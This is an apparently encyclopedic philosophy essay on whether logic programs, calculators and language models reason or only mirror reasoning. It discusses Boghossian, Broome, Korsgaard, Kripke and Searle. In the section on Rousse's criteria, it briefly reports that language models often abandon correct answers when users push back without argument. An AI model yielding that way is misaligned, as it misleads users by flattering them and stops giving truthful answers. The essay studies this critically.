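# Whether machines that follow rules reason or only mirror reasoning

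## What reasoning, following a rule and mirroring reasoning mean

Reasoning, or inference, is moving from some thoughts or statements to another, with the earlier ones serving as support for the later one. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Some hold that an engineered system (one whose behaviour results from a program people wrote or a training process they set up) can only mirror reasoning, which means producing the outputs that reasoning would produce without reasoning. Others hold that reasoning is a kind of process, and that anything that carries out that process is reasoning, whoever built it.

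A small inference can illustrate the disagreement. In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) describes waking up and recalling that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and picks his shoes accordingly. The thought is quick and nearly automatic, but Boghossian counts it as a conscious, voluntary act.

A hand-written logic program can reach the same conclusion. A programmer types in one fact, that it rained, and one rule, that the streets are wet if it rained. When asked whether the streets are wet, the program finds the rule whose conclusion matches the question, finds the rule's condition among the stored facts, and prints "yes". A proof checker instead starts with the whole argument, including the conclusion. It accepts the step if the second line has the form "if A then B", where A matches the first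 line and B matches the last, symbol for symbol, and otherwise rejects it.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the two premises and the word "so", it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is and produces "the streets are wet" piece by piece. The same output could come from some general way of handling "if", or merely from rain and wet streets often appearing together in its training text.

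A person may differ from a rule-following machine in that she sees that the premises support the conclusion, or in that other people can criticize her if they do not. These differences are harder to dismiss than belief in the premises or consciousness. People also reason from things they do not believe. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, points out that one may infer from a supposition, or from a claim one thinks false in order to show that it is false. It is also doubtful that reasoning has to be conscious. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, imagine a reader so absorbed in Descartes that she does not notice the flat door open and shut, but who later finds herself believing that her roommate is home. She knows that the landlord, who usually lets himself in, is abroad, and she seems to have used that knowledge without being aware of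 it.

### Arguments, rules and levels

The word "inference" can mean either an argument or an act. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) treats an argument as a set of propositions, one of them marked as the conclusion, and an inference as a movement of thought. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. If the three sentences about rain were printed on a poster after a wet night, the poster would carry a sound argument but would not be reasoning. Someone fooled by a neighbour's sprinkler into thinking it rained reasons well, but from a false premise, so the argument is unsound. In Boghossian's more extreme example, Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but it would be wrong to infer it from them in a single step. Soundness is therefore a property of the argument, whoever or whatever produced it, and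 this includes new proofs by AI systems.

Rules raise a similar problem, because something can conform to a rule without following it. A planet conforms to the law of gravity, but if it strayed from its predicted path, astronomers would look for an unseen mass or a fault in the law rather than accuse the planet of a mistake. A person who follows a rule can make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. For a person following the rule "add 2", continuing with 12, 14, 16 is correct and continuing with 13, 19, 20 is incorrect. Following a rule means doing what it requires *because of* the rule. This "because" is hard to explain even in the case of people, since a well-known sceptical argument concludes that no fact about a person settles which rule she follows.

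Some behaviour fits neither description well. In a 1974 passage quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described behaviour that shows a pattern although nobody producing it intends the pattern. The pattern appears because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it and weakened the tendency to depart from it. Sellars had language in mind, but his description is close to how engineers train a language model. This is one reason why there is no quick answer to whether such a model follows rules or only conforms to them.

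It also matters whether a whole system or only a part of it does the inferring. Psychologists often say that the visual system infers the shape and distance of things from flat, ambiguous images on the retina. Those processes are subpersonal, meaning that a part of the person carries them out rather than the person. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) write in *How LLMs Might Think* that a capacity can involve inference without its owner making any inference in using it. Similarly, if researchers found a component inside a language model that handles "if" correctly, they would still need an argument that the model infers, and not just the component.

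The last distinction is between irrational and arational. A rock is arational because it is not the kind of thing that reasons. An irrational thinker does reason, but badly. Gottlieb and colleagues give the example of a teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's mathematics homework and concludes that the pupil made a bad inference, not that the pupil made none. The same distinction applies when people cite a language model's blunders as proof that it does not reason. If the blunders are bad reasoning, the model reasons. They support the mirroring view only if they are something else, such as errors in a process that was never inference, and the blunders alone do not show which they are.

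### Programmed systems and trained systems

In the logic program, people wrote both the rule about rain and the search procedure that applies it before the machine ran. When the program prints "yes", a programmer can point to the lines responsible. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum note that a system could also go from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" by a fixed routine. That routine follows a rule, but not a logical one, because a logical rule ignores what the sentences are about. A program with a general procedure for "if A then B" would work equally well with premises about any other subject.

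*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a language model as layers of simple connected units, with a numerical weight on each connection. The model contains no line about rain. During training, which often uses trillions of words of text, the network repeatedly estimates what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained network is good at continuing text but not much use for anything else, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked.

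Reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer, go through further training. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the usual stages. The model first learns to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Developers then reward it for solutions that human judges prefer or, in mathematics and programming, that a program can verify.

So "it follows rules" means different things for the logic program and a language model. The logic program's code contains both the rule about wet streets and the rule for applying it. A language model's code covers multiplying and adding numbers and, during training, adjusting weights. If the trained model has a general way of dealing with conditionals, it developed through training, and researchers must discover it by experiment, much as they would in an animal. Millière and Buckner warn against the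 "redescription fallacy" of concluding that a model only predicts words because people trained it to predict the next word. The training objective explains how the model developed, but it doesn't fully describe what the model now does.

### The argument against machine reasoning

The case for saying that machines only mirror reasoning comes in several versions. Most of them draw on the following argument.

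1. An engineered system does only what its program or its training determines.
2. The standard by which its steps are right or wrong comes from its makers.
3. To reason is to draw a conclusion because one sees that one's premises support it, and to be answerable for it oneself.
4. So an engineered system mirrors reasoning and does not reason.

Premise (1) is hard to deny, at least if "determines" allows for the fact that many language models choose their words partly by chance, but it proves little alone. Genes and upbringing may determine what people do, yet few would conclude that nobody has ever reasoned. Premises (1), (2) and (3) also do not strictly entail (4) without the further assumption that a system whose makers fixed its behaviour and its standards cannot see for itself that a conclusion follows, or answer for that conclusion. This assumption needs a defence, because children also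 get their standards of good reasoning from other people, and we do not say that the conclusions they reach as adults are really their parents'.

Boghossian accepts both halves of premise (3), seeing and answering. The taking condition is his requirement that a thinker take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it because of that. On answering, he excludes "machine inferences" because we hold at most a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for them. But he stipulates that he is after the notion of inference that matters for judging how people manage their beliefs, and he grants that a looser notion may well fit what we call inference in animals and machines. His remark about responsibility also describes a practice that can change.

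Five views of machine reasoning divide over these premises.

The view that a reasoner must see that its premises support its conclusion depends on premise (3), especially the half about seeing, and not on (1) or (2). On this view, even a machine that assembled itself by accident in a scrapyard would not be reasoning if it did not see that its premises supported its conclusion.

People who hold that a machine's rules belong to its makers rely mainly on premise (2), with (1) as support. They can accept that the machine's steps are correct, but they object that this correctness comes from the makers.

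Others think that to reason is to be answerable to other people for what one says. They keep the answerability in (3) but drop the inner act of seeing, so they ask whether a machine can be one of the speakers who ask each other for reasons and give them. Where the machine's standards first came from does not settle that question, so (2) loses much of its force.

The view that reasoning is a process a machine can carry out denies premise (3). Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum provide the kind of account this view needs, although they write about minds, not computers. On their account, a system makes a basic inference when it moves from one sentence-like representation to another because of their form, and it is built so that it will do this unless something breaks down. The thinker does not need to represent the rule or endorse it. It only needs to conform to the rule because of how it is built,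 and not because of a chance association. Someone who accepts this account can grant (1) and (2) and still hold that a machine can reason.

Others say that language models associate and do not infer. Their conclusion is close to (4), but it covers only language models and they reach it by different arguments. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if these models think at all, one thought merely calls up another, as "salt" calls up "pepper". They suspect that machines in general could think. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT, if it did think, would not be responding correctly to its evidence, so it does not think. Neither argument relies on the makers' standards or the thinker's answerability. Both are about how a particular kind of system works, so little follows from them about the hand-written logic program.

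### What a difference in kind would be

The argument's conclusion, (4), is a claim about a difference in kind, meaning one that no amount of improvement in the same respect would remove. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) makes this claim by comparing AI to stage magic. Penn and Teller can devise ever more convincing illusions, but their methods are not of a type that could produce real magic. Similarly, he argues, refining AI systems produces only a more convincing simulation, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning.

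One way to resist this distinction is to say that the difference is a matter of degree. Gottlieb and colleagues attribute this position to Cameron Buckner, who considers inference a refined form of association. His example is lions that have learned from experience that giraffes, usually too dangerous to hunt, become safe prey when stuck in a sandy riverbed. Another way is to say that simulating some things, such as addition but not storms, amounts to doing them, because the simulation produces the real result. Kempt and Lavie place reasoning in the same category as addition. They claim that a model that imitates thinking aloud, tests the paths it produces and revises them is carrying out a form of reasoning, though a more brittle one than ours. Feser's remark about form and meaning does not settle the matter against them. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, human inference also runs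 on the form of representations, so responding to form cannot by itself separate the machine from the person. Feser needs the further claim that people grasp meaning in a way no such process could supply.

Sound outputs cannot settle whether a machine reasons or only mirrors reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each remark in a huge table of stored replies. Everything it says may be sensible, but hardly anyone would say that it reasons. Language models do not literally work this way. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they produce text found nowhere in their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited. But Block's machine shows that very different processes can produce the same outputs, so good outputs are at best evidence of reasoning. They are not a sign of simulation either, if a perfect simulation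 would produce the same outputs as real reasoning. Anyone who claims that the two differ in kind has to find the difference somewhere other than the outputs.

One way to judge whether a machine reasons is to examine the process inside it, but for some critics even that would not be enough. The Pursuit of Liberalism's *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning* borrows the philosopher's zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life. It uses "zombie reasoning" to mean something that can match the outputs of a free agent's reasoning, and even some of its processes, but still falls short because it lacks that inner life.

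## The view that a reasoner must see that its premises support its conclusion

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (better known as the *Groundwork*), Kant made an influential proposal about what distinguishes reasoning from its imitation. Everything in nature works according to laws, he wrote, but only rational beings can act according to their conception of laws. A planet moves according to the law of gravity without having any conception of it. Someone who returns a lost wallet because she thinks people ought to return what isn't theirs is acting on her conception of a law.

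Kant was writing about action, but the contrast also applies to belief. The logic program derives "the streets are wet" in accordance with a rule about conditionals. A person can consider whether that rule is a good one, and draw her conclusion because she thinks it is.

Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, develops Kant's idea into an account of where reasons come from. An animal, she thinks, perceives a world already sorted into things to eat, flee or care for, so its perceptions more or less determine what it does. Human beings are also aware of how their perceptions incline them. Suppose someone sees a wet pavement and feels inclined to believe that it rained. Once she notices the inclination, she has to decide whether to go along with it, since a neighbour's sprinkler may have wet the pavement. Korsgaard calls this gap between the inclination and the belief "reflective distance".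 If the person endorses the wet pavement as a ground for her belief, it becomes her reason, whereas in a creature without this kind of self-consciousness it would simply have been the cause.

Korsgaard also distinguishes following a rational requirement from having beliefs that happen to fit it. A person follows a requirement by taking it as an instruction, as a cook follows a recipe, and using it to get from one step to the next. Someone could have consistent beliefs without having done this.

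She is confident that people have this capacity largely because of how thinking appears from the inside. She is more cautious about other animals, and leaves how their perceptions produce their actions to further philosophical and empirical work.

### Frege's description and the taking condition

Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, described inferring as making a judgment "because we are cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". *Fregean Inferences* points out that he thought of inference as an act. Logicians today, by contrast, mostly study which propositions follow from which.

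His description is too strict. People can be cognisant only of what is true, but they often infer from false premises, or from premises that do not support their conclusion. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, therefore replaces being cognisant with "taking". His taking condition is that inferring q from p always involves "the thinker taking p to support q and drawing q because of that fact".

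The condition requires a reasoner both to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion from them. A thinker can do the first without the second. For example, a juror might agree that the fingerprints support a guilty verdict but have become convinced of the defendant's guilt only because she dislikes his face.

Taking premises to support a conclusion is also weaker than seeing that they do. A gambler who bets on black because red has come up ten times takes the run of reds to support his bet, but he can't see that it does, because it doesn't. Boghossian thinks that in good reasoning, the reasoner also has an intuition that the premises support the conclusion, which backs up the taking. On the full view, then, every inference requires taking, and a good one also requires something like seeing.

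In some cases, it is easy to see that a reasoner takes her premises to support her conclusion. Before the 2016 American presidential election, most commentators assumed that Donald Trump would lose. Anyone who asked what the polls showed, noticed that they were consistent with a Trump victory, and revised her opinion for that reason went through every stage explicitly. But the quick inference about the wet streets seems to involve no thought about what supports what.

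Boghossian replies that the taking is tacit. People with a new phone at first follow the steps for unlocking it deliberately. Later they unlock it while thinking about something else, but the rule still guides them, and if the phone fails to unlock they try to recall the rule. He adds that introspection is a poor guide here, since a person looking around a room accepts dozens of things about it without any distinctive feeling of accepting them.

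This defence is reasonable, but it rules out one argument that machines don't reason. If a taking need not feel like anything, the absence of that feeling in a machine doesn't show that the machine lacks takings. We would need some other sign of whether it has them, such as the part a taking plays in what the thinker goes on to do.

The condition is controversial even when applied to people. Wright and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, would drop it, and many of its defenders worry about Lewis Carroll's regress, in which applying a rule seems to require another inference. Shea looks for a middle position in the psychology of metacognition, the mind's monitoring of its own processes. On this proposal, appreciating an inference takes more than moving from one thought to another but less than an explicit belief about the inference.

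### What the condition explains

One purpose of the condition is to separate inference from other ways in which one belief causes another. *Responses* (Broome 2016) gives an example. You notice the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop, and this reminds you of something you had completely forgotten, that a building stood there long ago. Your belief about the sun caused your belief about the building, but you did not infer the second from the first.

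The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has proposed something like the view that a transition between thoughts is an inference when it depends on what the thoughts are about. Boghossian's counterexample is a gloomy character out of a Woody Allen film who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world". The second thought comes to him because of what the first is about, but he is not drawing a conclusion.

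Requiring that the first thought really support the second would be too strict, because it would rule out bad inferences. Boghossian concludes that the gloomy man isn't reasoning because he doesn't think his having fun supports the claim about suffering. If he did think so, he would be reasoning, though badly.

The same difference explains why people can criticize one another's inferences. Valaris argues in *What Reasoning Might Be* that someone who infers carelessly can be accused of haste or bias, whereas someone who mistakes a friend's tiredness for anger has suffered something closer to an optical illusion, because the system that reads faces operates outside her awareness. Boghossian gives a similar case of a man who does not know that he is colour-blind. His judgments about colours are faulty, but it would be wrong to call him irrational for making them.

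The philosopher Mark Richard doubts that criticism requires this much. He compares a reasoner to a vice-president of quality control, who is responsible for what comes off the assembly line though she never assembles anything herself. Perhaps people are responsible for their inferences in the same way, by reviewing the beliefs that some automatic process produces. Boghossian replies that this makes people responsible for the belief but leaves out the reasoning that led to it. They would be just as responsible for a belief that popped into their heads. He adds that any review they carry out is itself reasoning of the kind Richard's account was supposed to do without. This second objection is the better one, because it shows that Richard has not eliminated deliberate reasoning, but it leaves open how much of everyday inference is deliberate.

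Boghossian also finds evidence in how people talk. It is always appropriate to put "so" or "therefore" before a conclusion, and it is hard to say what these words express if not that the speaker takes the premises to support it. It would also be very odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but that's a bad inference". The speaker seems to contradict herself, and on the taking condition this is because her last remark denies what she took for granted in drawing the conclusion.

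Boghossian thinks that an ordinary person could not infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, even if she were willing to reason badly, because she could not take the axioms alone to support the theorem. He makes an exception for someone like Ramanujan, to whom far more about numbers was obvious. Yet one can imagine a creature wired to make that same leap, since its builders could wire in any transition without needing the creature to approve of it. This is Boghossian's best argument for a difference in kind, and it applies directly to machines.

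He argues for the condition as a whole by elimination. The other accounts he considers fail to separate inference from association, and he can find no obvious alternative to taking. His argument is therefore open to challenge by anyone who finds one.

### Broome's account

John Broome agrees that reasoning is more than causation and that it is something people do, but he thinks it a mistake to build the taking condition into the theory from the start. On his account, reasoning is operating on the contents of one's attitudes by following a rule, and so arriving at a new attitude. The contents are what one believes or intends, for example that it rained and that if it rained the streets are wet. The reasoner thinks about rain and streets, and need not think about her beliefs.

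The question then depends almost entirely on what it is to follow a rule. Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, analyses it as acting on a disposition both to do a certain thing and for doing it to seem right. Suppose one person picks a number at random and says "125", while another works out 68 + 57 and gives the same answer. Both were disposed to say it, but only the second person's answer seems right to her by the standard of a rule. Broome means that she recognizes that she could be wrong, that it would make sense to check, as it would not for a random pick, and that she would give the answer up if it no longer seemed right on checking. He does not mean that she has a certain feeling.

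Wittgenstein had objected that if whatever seems right to someone is right, there is no "right" for her to aim at. Broome answers with the example of a person adding up a long column of figures. She gets a total that seems right, but she may have slipped, so she adds the column again, and perhaps a third time. The total that would come up most often over many attempts is the right one by the rule she is following, even if her way of adding is peculiar. What seems right on one occasion can therefore differ from what is right, and she can try to make the two match.

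In Broome's account, taking the premises to support the conclusion is a by-product of reasoning. If someone is disposed to believe the conclusion when she believes the premises, and for this to seem right to her, then she implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion. Broome accepts that she thereby satisfies Boghossian's condition, but he denies that this is what makes her a reasoner. He compares it to the fact that voters have two legs, which isn't what gives them the vote. She also doesn't have to think she has a reason to believe the conclusion, just as a person can follow a rule of avoiding the lines on the pavement without thinking there is any reason to.

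This condition is weaker than Korsgaard's, and it is easier to imagine a machine that meets it. Valaris thinks it is too weak. Suppose a hypnotist has disposed you to believe that you hear trumpets every time you come to believe that it is raining. Valaris argues that you still aren't reasoning, even if the hypnotist also makes the step seem right to you. Broome could reply that seeming right includes a readiness to check and to think again, which an ordinary hypnotic suggestion would leave out. But a more thorough hypnotist could presumably implant that as well. Training also instills dispositions from outside, so if Valaris is right, training a model to recheck its answers would not be enough to make it a reasoner.

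### Rousse's criteria for artificial systems

Boghossian and Broome both ask what makes a single step an inference. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, asks what a whole system would need to be like to make up its own mind. Rousse distinguishes having experiences from "reflective self-consciousness", which includes the ability to evaluate one's beliefs and revise them for reasons. A cat that has learned to connect the sound of a tin opener with food has experiences, but on this view it cannot ask whether the sound is good evidence that food is coming.

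Rousse describes reflective self-consciousness in terms of agency, normativity and unity. Agency is the power to settle what one believes. A person asked whether she thinks a food truck is closed normally looks at the truck instead of searching her own mind. But if she discovers from her own behaviour that she has a prejudice she rejects, she learns about that belief as an observer would. Normativity means that a belief is a commitment that can turn out wrong, so she ought to withdraw her judgment if the truck's window opens again. Unity means that she can bring the dark sky, the smell of rain and the closing window together as evidence about one question. The idea of unity comes from Kant, who held that the thought "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations.

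From this Rousse derives four requirements for an artificial system:

1. It keeps what it has asserted as commitments, which last from one interaction to the next.
2. It detects conflicts among those commitments, and between them and new evidence.
3. It is motivated to resolve the conflicts because it aims at the truth, and not just at a satisfying reply.
4. It revises a commitment because something has shown the commitment to be mistaken, and the revision lasts.

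Rousse thinks current language models clearly fall short. Training largely fixes their internal structure, and in standard use they retain nothing from one conversation to the next. They also often give in when a user challenges a correct answer without any argument, which training on human ratings encourages. Rousse thinks a model that says it was mistaken is producing a reply that suits the conversation, not withdrawing something it held.

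Some of these complaints are more serious than others. Keeping lasting records and detecting conflicts are engineering problems, and Rousse mentions existing research on both. Different training could make a model less likely to give in too easily, though a merely stubborn model would be no closer to aiming at the truth. The objection therefore depends mostly on the third requirement and on the word "because" in the fourth, which Rousse says means more than a causal relation. It is hard to think of an observation that would show whether a system met these conditions.

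The criteria are also stricter than inference requires. Someone with severe amnesia may forget within minutes what she has just asserted, but if she remembers the rain long enough to conclude that the streets are wet, she has surely made an inference. Failing the first requirement may therefore show that a system is not a reflective subject in Rousse's sense, but not that it never infers.

### A calculator, a proof checker and a language model

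A calculator fails almost every requirement on the list. It shows 125 for 68 + 57, but it follows the laws of arithmetic much as a planet follows the law of gravity. It has no beliefs to serve as premises or conclusions, so it cannot take one to support another. Nor does its answer seem right to it. In Broome's example, the person using the calculator may suspect that she pressed a wrong key, but the calculator has no such suspicion and has correctly added the numbers it received.

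The proof checker comes closer, since accepting a step looks rather like taking the premises to support the conclusion. But it plainly fails the other half of the condition, because it doesn't draw the conclusion. Its user supplied the conclusion, and after the check the program holds no view about whether the streets are wet.

An engineer could easily fix this by having the program store every conclusion it verifies as a fact for later use, so that its verdict would cause it to accept the conclusion. Boghossian would presumably still object that the verdict is itself a wired-in transition. If the programmer had entered a rule that allows any conclusion to follow from any premise, the program would have approved nonsense just as readily. In Korsgaard's terms, it cannot step back from its rules and ask whether passing its test is a reason to believe anything. The objection has force, but Boghossian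 also holds that people's most basic takings rest on intuition and not on further argument, so he must explain what an intuition has that a wired-in verdict lacks.

The dispute is harder with a language model, because the model can produce the outward signs of taking its premises to support its conclusion. If asked whether the rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet, it will answer yes. If given the reverse argument, that the streets are wet and so it rained, it may well answer that burst pipes or street cleaners could have wet them. It can also criticize a draft of its own answer, which looks like Korsgaard's stepping back.

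A model may fail the part of the taking condition that the juror failed, which is that the conclusion has to come *from* the taking. It might write "so the streets are wet" because the phrase is familiar, and endorse the argument separately when asked. It would then resemble the gloomy man if he made up a connection between his fun and the world's suffering when challenged. Broome's test gives a mixed result too, since a model that abandons a correct answer under pressure is ready to withdraw it but has not done so as a result of checking. A model's remarks about its own reasoning can't settle whether its conclusions depend on anything like an assessment of support, because that is a question about its inner workings.

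### Whether any machine must fail

Giving a calculator more digits or making a proof checker faster does not bring it any closer to taking a premise as support for a conclusion. In that sense, conforming to a rule differs in kind from drawing a conclusion because one takes it to follow. The taking condition distinguishes these two ways of reaching a conclusion, but it does not imply that every possible machine is limited to the first.

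Rousse does not make the further claim. Rousse offers the four requirements as possible targets for designers and takes seriously other philosophers' speculation that a system might meet such standards without having any experiences.

Boghossian's argument about wired-in transitions shows that a transition is not an inference merely because somebody has wired it in. It doesn't show that a system made of such transitions could never also take some of its steps because it approves of them. Broome concedes that processes below the level of the person determine what seems right to her, just as they move her fingers when she signs a letter. She is still the one who signs it. If such causes prevented a system from taking its premises to support its conclusion, they would prevent people from doing so too.

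Someone who wants the stronger conclusion therefore has to add a premise. They could add that taking premises to support a conclusion requires consciousness, and that no machine could be conscious. Boghossian does count such takings as conscious states, even when there is nothing it feels like to have them. But Rousse, who doubts that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, considers that question empirical and still unsettled.

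Another candidate comes from Kant himself. In the passage Korsgaard uses as the epigraph to her essay, he says that a person belongs to the world of sense as far as her perceptions go, but must count herself as part of an "intellectual world" with regard to whatever pure activity there is in her. If reasoning is activity of that sort, engineers could not produce it just by arranging natural causes. But natural causes also produced human beings, so a Kantian who takes this line has to explain why humans can belong to both worlds when machines cannot. Korsgaard herself explains reason in terms of a form of self-consciousness, and her explanation does not depend on what the self-conscious being is made of.

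## The view that a machine's rules belong to its makers

Natural causes produced both people and machines, but some philosophers think machines differ because they also have makers. When a calculator multiplies two numbers and shows the wrong answer, it has failed to do what its designers built it to do. These philosophers argue that without the designers, nothing would make the answer wrong. The best argument for this view comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed it from a puzzle he had raised about people.

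### Addition and quaddition

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, so the particular number doesn't matter.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Kripke imagined a sceptic who tells you that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quaddition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition, with ⊕ as the sign for quaddition:

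- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits this rule as well as it fits addition.

The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but he doubts that you were adding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants you access to every fact about your past behaviour and your own mind that might be relevant, and asks which of them makes it true that you meant addition.

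You might reply that you learned a general procedure, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way, with an exception for large heaps. You might say instead that you were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for you to take in before you die, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. He also objects that a disposition is a fact about what you would say, whereas meaning addition settles what you ought to say. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers, but we don't conclude that she means some other function for which her answers are right.

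Kripke found it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything by any word. He offered a solution on Wittgenstein's behalf that appeals to agreement within a community.

### The argument about machines

Kripke hinted at a related argument about machines in a footnote to the book and developed it in unpublished lectures. Burgess (2016) sets it out in *Kripke on Functionalism*, working from a transcript of a 1984 lecture in which Kripke spoke for himself and not for Wittgenstein.

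He was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state, like a step in a program, is defined by the job it does. A mechanical adder carries the one by turning a gear, and an electronic adder does the same job by sending a pulse. If the mind is like a program running on the brain, then when someone multiplies in her head, something must make it true that her brain is running a program for multiplication.

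One suggestion is that a program multiplies if it gives the product for any two inputs, but no real device passes this test, because brains and computers have limited storage. They are more realistically compared to a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit from the right, because it only has to keep track of whether to carry a one. It can't multiply numbers of any length this way. To multiply 1,000,000 by itself, it would have to keep printing zeros after the incoming digits had run out, and then print a 1 in the right place. If the numbers are long enough, it doesn't have enough states to count the zeros.

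A functionalist could instead compare the brain to a Turing machine, which has unlimited storage. But Kripke points out that a Turing machine is an abstract program, and any physical thing that runs it will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down for good. Its actual outputs therefore don't cover every pair of numbers, and other functions fit them equally well.

Burgess calls one such function "nultiplication". Let N be a power of ten larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Nultiplying two numbers gives their product if they are less than N, and zero otherwise. Thirteen times fourteen is 182 either way. (Computers can in fact multiply numbers of eighty or ninety digits easily, but the example works just as well with an N too long for any computer to store digit by digit.)

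The natural reply is that the device *would* give the product if it did not malfunction. Burgess considers Kripke's answer the most crucial point in the whole discussion. A thing malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and physics has no concept of what a thing is supposed to do. In physical terms, we can say only that the device is malfunctioning *if we consider it as* a multiplying device, or as a nultiplying device. If it prints zero for enormous numbers, it is faulty as a multiplying device but working correctly as a nultiplying device. So the reply helps only if something has already settled which description applies.

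Jeff Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes a circular problem. We have to idealize a machine's behaviour, ignoring its breakdowns, to know which function it computes, but we can't idealize its behaviour without already knowing the function.

The designers of an ordinary calculator intended it to multiply, so multiplication is the standard by which it succeeds or fails. A device that fell from the sky, as Kripke put it, would have no such standard.

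### A slipping gear

The problem also arises for small numbers. A mechanical calculator might have a worn gear that slips whenever the fourth wheel should turn. For 25 × 50 it would show 250 instead of 1,250, and for 30 × 40 it would show 200 instead of 1,200. It would seem to be multiplying badly, but it would also be correctly giving the last three digits of each product.

That is a perfectly good function. Many computer processors are designed to do something similar, keeping only as many digits as a register can hold, and programmers sometimes rely on this. If the owner wanted a machine for finding last digits, a mechanic who replaced the gear would break it. In a blog post on Kripke's argument, Feser makes the general point that, relative to an eccentric enough program, a stuck gear is working correctly and one that moves freely is faulty.

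Some of his readers objected that we can find out which rule a machine follows by looking inside it. A former programmer among them wrote that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could certainly work out whether it added or quadded. He is partly right, since an engineer who opened the slipping calculator could predict what it would show for inputs it had never received. But she would not know from this whether the slip was damage or design. Scratches on the gear might be good evidence that nobody wanted it to slip, but that is evidence about what the designer intended.

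The circuits of an electronic machine don't even determine which logical operation they perform. Some gates give a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Such a gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if high voltage stands for 0.

This view doesn't imply that a machine computes whatever anyone likes. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues against Hilary Putnam's claim that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. Kripke's argument can still hold if Chalmers is right, because it needs only two functions that fit the same device and give different answers for some inputs. The view also doesn't imply that malfunctions are unreal. Baker, in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, holds that having an intended function is part of what it is to be an artefact, so a telephone's malfunctions are as real as anything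 else about it. On her view, a malfunctioning calculator really does make mistakes, even though it would make none if nobody had intended it for anything.

Edward Stabler, who had attended one of Kripke's talks, tried to show in *Kripke on Functionalism and Automata* (1987) that the standard account of computing avoids the circle. He chose about the simplest device possible, a conductor that passes on however many voltage pulses it receives. Physical laws guarantee that it does this under normal conditions. Stabler concluded that it computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged.

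Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, replies with a rival function called "quidentity". Suppose the conductor can carry at most ten pulses and gives no output for more. Quidentity returns every number up to ten unchanged and returns zero for anything higher. If the conductor's rule is quidentity, it is working correctly, and it would be faulty if it passed on eleven pulses. Stabler can't show that the rule is identity by appealing to normal conditions. If "normal" means what physical laws lead us to expect, it is normal for this conductor to give no output above ten pulses. If "normal" means working as the device should, we have to know the rule first.

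### The Chinese room and borrowed meaning

Kripke's argument is about which function a machine computes. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer's symbols mean nothing to the computer, whatever function it computes. He imagined himself in a room with an English instruction book for responding to Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes to those in the book, copies out the shapes listed as the response, and passes them back. The instructions are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, yet Searle understands neither the questions nor his answers.

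A computer running the same program would do nothing more than Searle does, so he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The characters mean something to the people who wrote the instructions and the people who read the answers. If this is right, when the logic program prints that the streets are wet, the words are about streets only for its users, and the program can hardly have drawn a conclusion about them.

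According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like a computer's processor, and the whole system, including the book and his notes, is what understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because a man who had memorised the book might contain a system that understood Chinese even though he did not, just as a person's visual system works out distances without her knowing how. Defenders of the systems reply still need a reason beyond the system's good answers to think that it understands.

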